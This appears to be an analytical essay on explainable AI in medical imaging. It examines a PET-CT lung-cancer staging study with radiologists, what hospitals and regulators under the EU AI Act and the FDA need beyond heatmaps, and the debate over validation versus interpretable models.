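In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists from eight British institutions judged how far lung cancers had spread. Each worked on three cases, one for each type of explanation: a heatmap, a plot of the features a model had learned, and a decision tree showing how the model determined the stage. They first staged each case alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation and again after seeing its explanation.

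Six of the nine radiologists who gave a complete ranking put heatmaps first, mainly because they were easy to use and related directly to the scan. All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt an AI with heatmaps than one without an explanation. Yet the explanations led to only one change of stage, which came after a feature plot.

The explanations may have been useful even though the radiologists made few revisions. A radiologist who had already chosen the right stage had nothing to correct, and the researchers had deliberately altered one recommendation for each participant, which a good radiologist should have rejected. But the study reports only opinions and revisions, not whether the explanations made the radiologists' final staging more accurate.

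The claim that all three types were significantly useful is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested the usefulness ratings against 1, the lowest point on a five-point scale. No rating could fall below that point, so even "slightly useful" counted in favour of the explanation. Heatmaps were the most popular type, but their median usefulness was 3.5, compared with 4.0 for each of the other two.

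The participants' initials match those of ten of the study's authors, so they may have been more favourable towards explanations than other radiologists. A consultant's reports, rather than an AI model, supplied both the recommendations and the explanations, so the heatmaps could not misrepresent a model in the way a real attribution map can.

In the interviews, participants often blamed the explanation when it exposed bad reasoning by the simulated AI. A company that chose its explanations by popularity might therefore discard the ones that reveal its model's faults. Participants also wanted to choose how much detail they saw, with a simple display for easy cases and more detail for difficult ones.

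### Hospitals that buy a classifier

A hospital manager has to choose a product for thousands of future patients, so an explanation of one scan is of limited use. The manager mainly needs to know how often the product will be wrong, and for which patients. If a classifier misses 10 per cent of tumours, a demonstration with 20 randomly chosen tumours has a 12 per cent chance of showing no misses. A salesperson who picks the cases can guarantee that result, and good heatmaps will make the demonstration more persuasive.

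Of the radiologists who responded to Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 78 per cent wanted models validated outside the place where they were developed, for example at several hospitals, and 74 per cent wanted prospective validation, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive. Such studies measure the errors that a buyer needs to know about.

Heatmaps are also hard to compare between products. Durak and colleagues note that two companies can both advertise explainable AI, but there is no accepted standard for judging which product's explanations are better. A buyer can at least ask whether the company has tested its attribution method on the classifier it is selling, and whether the heatmaps helped clinicians reject wrong outputs.

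### What European law requires

Most obligations in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) examines these obligations using the example of a system that helps intensive-care coordinators decide which patients can move to another ward. The paper finds that the Act mainly regulates providers, which develop a system or have it developed and bring it to market, and deployers, which use it. It also finds that the Act includes little about what the clinicians who work with the system need.

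The provisions most relevant to explanations are as follows:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its performance and limitations |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, interpret its output and override it |
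| 26 | Deployer | Trained and competent overseers, use according to the instructions, and notice to people whom its decisions affect |
| 86 | Deployer | A clear explanation, for an affected person who asks, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

None of these articles requires a heatmap. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help an overseer, and Article 13 requires information about a system's explanatory features where it has them. A provider might satisfy both without a heatmap, through clear instructions, reliable confidence scores and training. A heatmap alone would not satisfy Article 13, because it doesn't show how accurate the system is or where it fails. Hummel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can support transparency and oversight but can't achieve compliance alone.

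Article 14 also calls for providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A persuasive heatmap could make this bias worse, so a provider should have evidence that people using a heatmap catch more of the system's errors before counting it as a means of oversight. The PET-CT study describes its explanations as information for oversight in accordance with the Act, but its ratings and single change of stage don't show that users catch more errors.

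These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postpones the high-risk obligations, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

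The obligations for medical devices may change further before then. The official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. European standards bodies are also developing technical standards that should make the Act's general wording more concrete.

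### What affected people can demand

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but Durak and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to medical devices. It covers most of the stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants from video interviews. A heatmap over an applicant's face would be a poor explanation. It might show that the mouth affected the score, but not what the software measured there or how much weight the employer gave the score.

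It is less clear when this right takes effect. The amendment postpones only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 would be 2 August 2026. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

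The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, also requires transparency about some automated decisions. Durak and colleagues caution against reading it as a universal right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. Patients in Europe therefore have no general legal right to see the attribution map behind a diagnosis, and it is doubtful whether the map would help them. They may care more about whether a doctor checked the result and how to get a second opinion, but patients were not asked about this in either the survey of radiologists or the PET-CT study.

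### What the US regulator asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many imaging products as medical devices. Some decision-support software is exempt if it lets clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations. Durak and colleagues explain that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however transparent it is. Adding a heatmap to an X-ray classifier therefore doesn't exempt it from device regulation.

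The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 and for transparency in 2024. The principles recommend that companies disclose a device's intended use, its performance in different groups of patients, the characteristics of its data, its limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works. They are not binding and don't prescribe an explanation method. Most of the recommended disclosures describe the device across many patients, which an attribution map for one image cannot do.

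### Explanation, validation or a different kind of model?

Some critics reject heatmaps for high-stakes decisions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. A heatmap shows where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was, so a doctor who sees a bright patch on a lung may assume that the model noticed what a doctor would notice there. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation, because it measures a model's accuracy directly, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors.

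Unlike Ghassemi and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be required, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals and so can pass validation there. But a heatmap probably wouldn't reveal that a classifier was exploiting a difference in infection rates between men and women. Validation that reported accuracy separately for each sex could reveal it, because a patient's sex can't help the classifier tell infected men from uninfected men. This favours Ghassemi and colleagues' position, provided that researchers report more than overall accuracy.

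Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can follow from the start. An explanation simpler than the black box can't reproduce everything the model does, so it must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For images, one such model is a prototype network, which compares parts of a picture with stored examples and calculates its prediction from the similarities. Merlin's users liked mock-ups of prototype-based explanations best.

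Rudin's argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. But the measurements in an occlusion map can all be correct and still leave most of the model unexplained. Readers go wrong when they infer more than was measured, for example that an unmarked patch contains no evidence.

Prototype networks can be misunderstood too. Such a network does calculate how similar two patches are, but a radiologist may think it is comparing their shapes when it is comparing their brightness. Durak and colleagues warn that badly designed prototypes can mislead people, but they still see a strong case for preferring an interpretable model if it performs as well as a black box. They cite both Ghassemi and colleagues and Rudin for this view, although Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation and Rudin recommends interpretable models. A hospital could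 validate a black box thoroughly, or install an interpretable model without checking that it works on local patients.

Durak and colleagues defend heatmaps as a way for radiologists to question a model's output, and compare them to cockpit instruments, which pilots rely on while knowing their limits. The comparison is too generous to heatmaps, because manufacturers calibrate cockpit instruments against known values, while researchers rarely test explanations in radiology formally. A review that Durak and colleagues cite found 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that used a particular form of deep learning. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one used a formal measure of their quality.

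Their more practical argument is that hospitals already use black-box models, which someone has to audit. A heatmap that highlights a label or the edge of a scan gives the auditor something to investigate. It can also help a radiologist show a colleague where to look, if it reliably marks the right spot. Neither use requires a doctor to treat a good-looking map as confirmation of a diagnosis.

Newer models that process both images and text can produce written explanations, which may appeal to users who complain that heatmaps don't show why an area matters. But these explanations may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Durak and colleagues recommend checking them separately for clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness to the prediction process.

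### Which questions a map can answer

The table matches typical questions to what an attribution map can contribute, assuming that tests have shown the method to be reasonably faithful for the classifier in question:

| Who is asking | Question | What a map can contribute | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the classifier rely on a shortcut? | Clues to shortcuts with a visible location | Edited images and data from new sources |
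| Developer | Why does it confuse two classes? | A contrastive map of the areas that separate them | Tests of which property of those areas matters |
| App user | Is this identification correct? | Little, since a map may highlight the bird either way | A reliable confidence score |
| App user | How can I get a better result? | Occasionally a hint that the app missed an important part | Advice on taking the photograph |
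| Radiologist | Where should I look again? | A place to check | Evidence that the map locates lesions well, or a detection network |
| Radiologist | Is this diagnosis right? | At most a reason for doubt | Clinical evidence and an estimate of the model's uncertainty |
| Hospital manager | How often will it fail on our patients? | Nothing directly | External and prospective validation, with results for each patient group |
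| Regulator | Can staff interpret and override the system? | Supporting evidence, if experiments show that maps help people catch errors | Clear instructions, trained staff and tests with users |
| Affected person | Why did I get this decision, and can I contest it? | The location of some of the evidence | The reasons in words, the system's role and a way to appeal |
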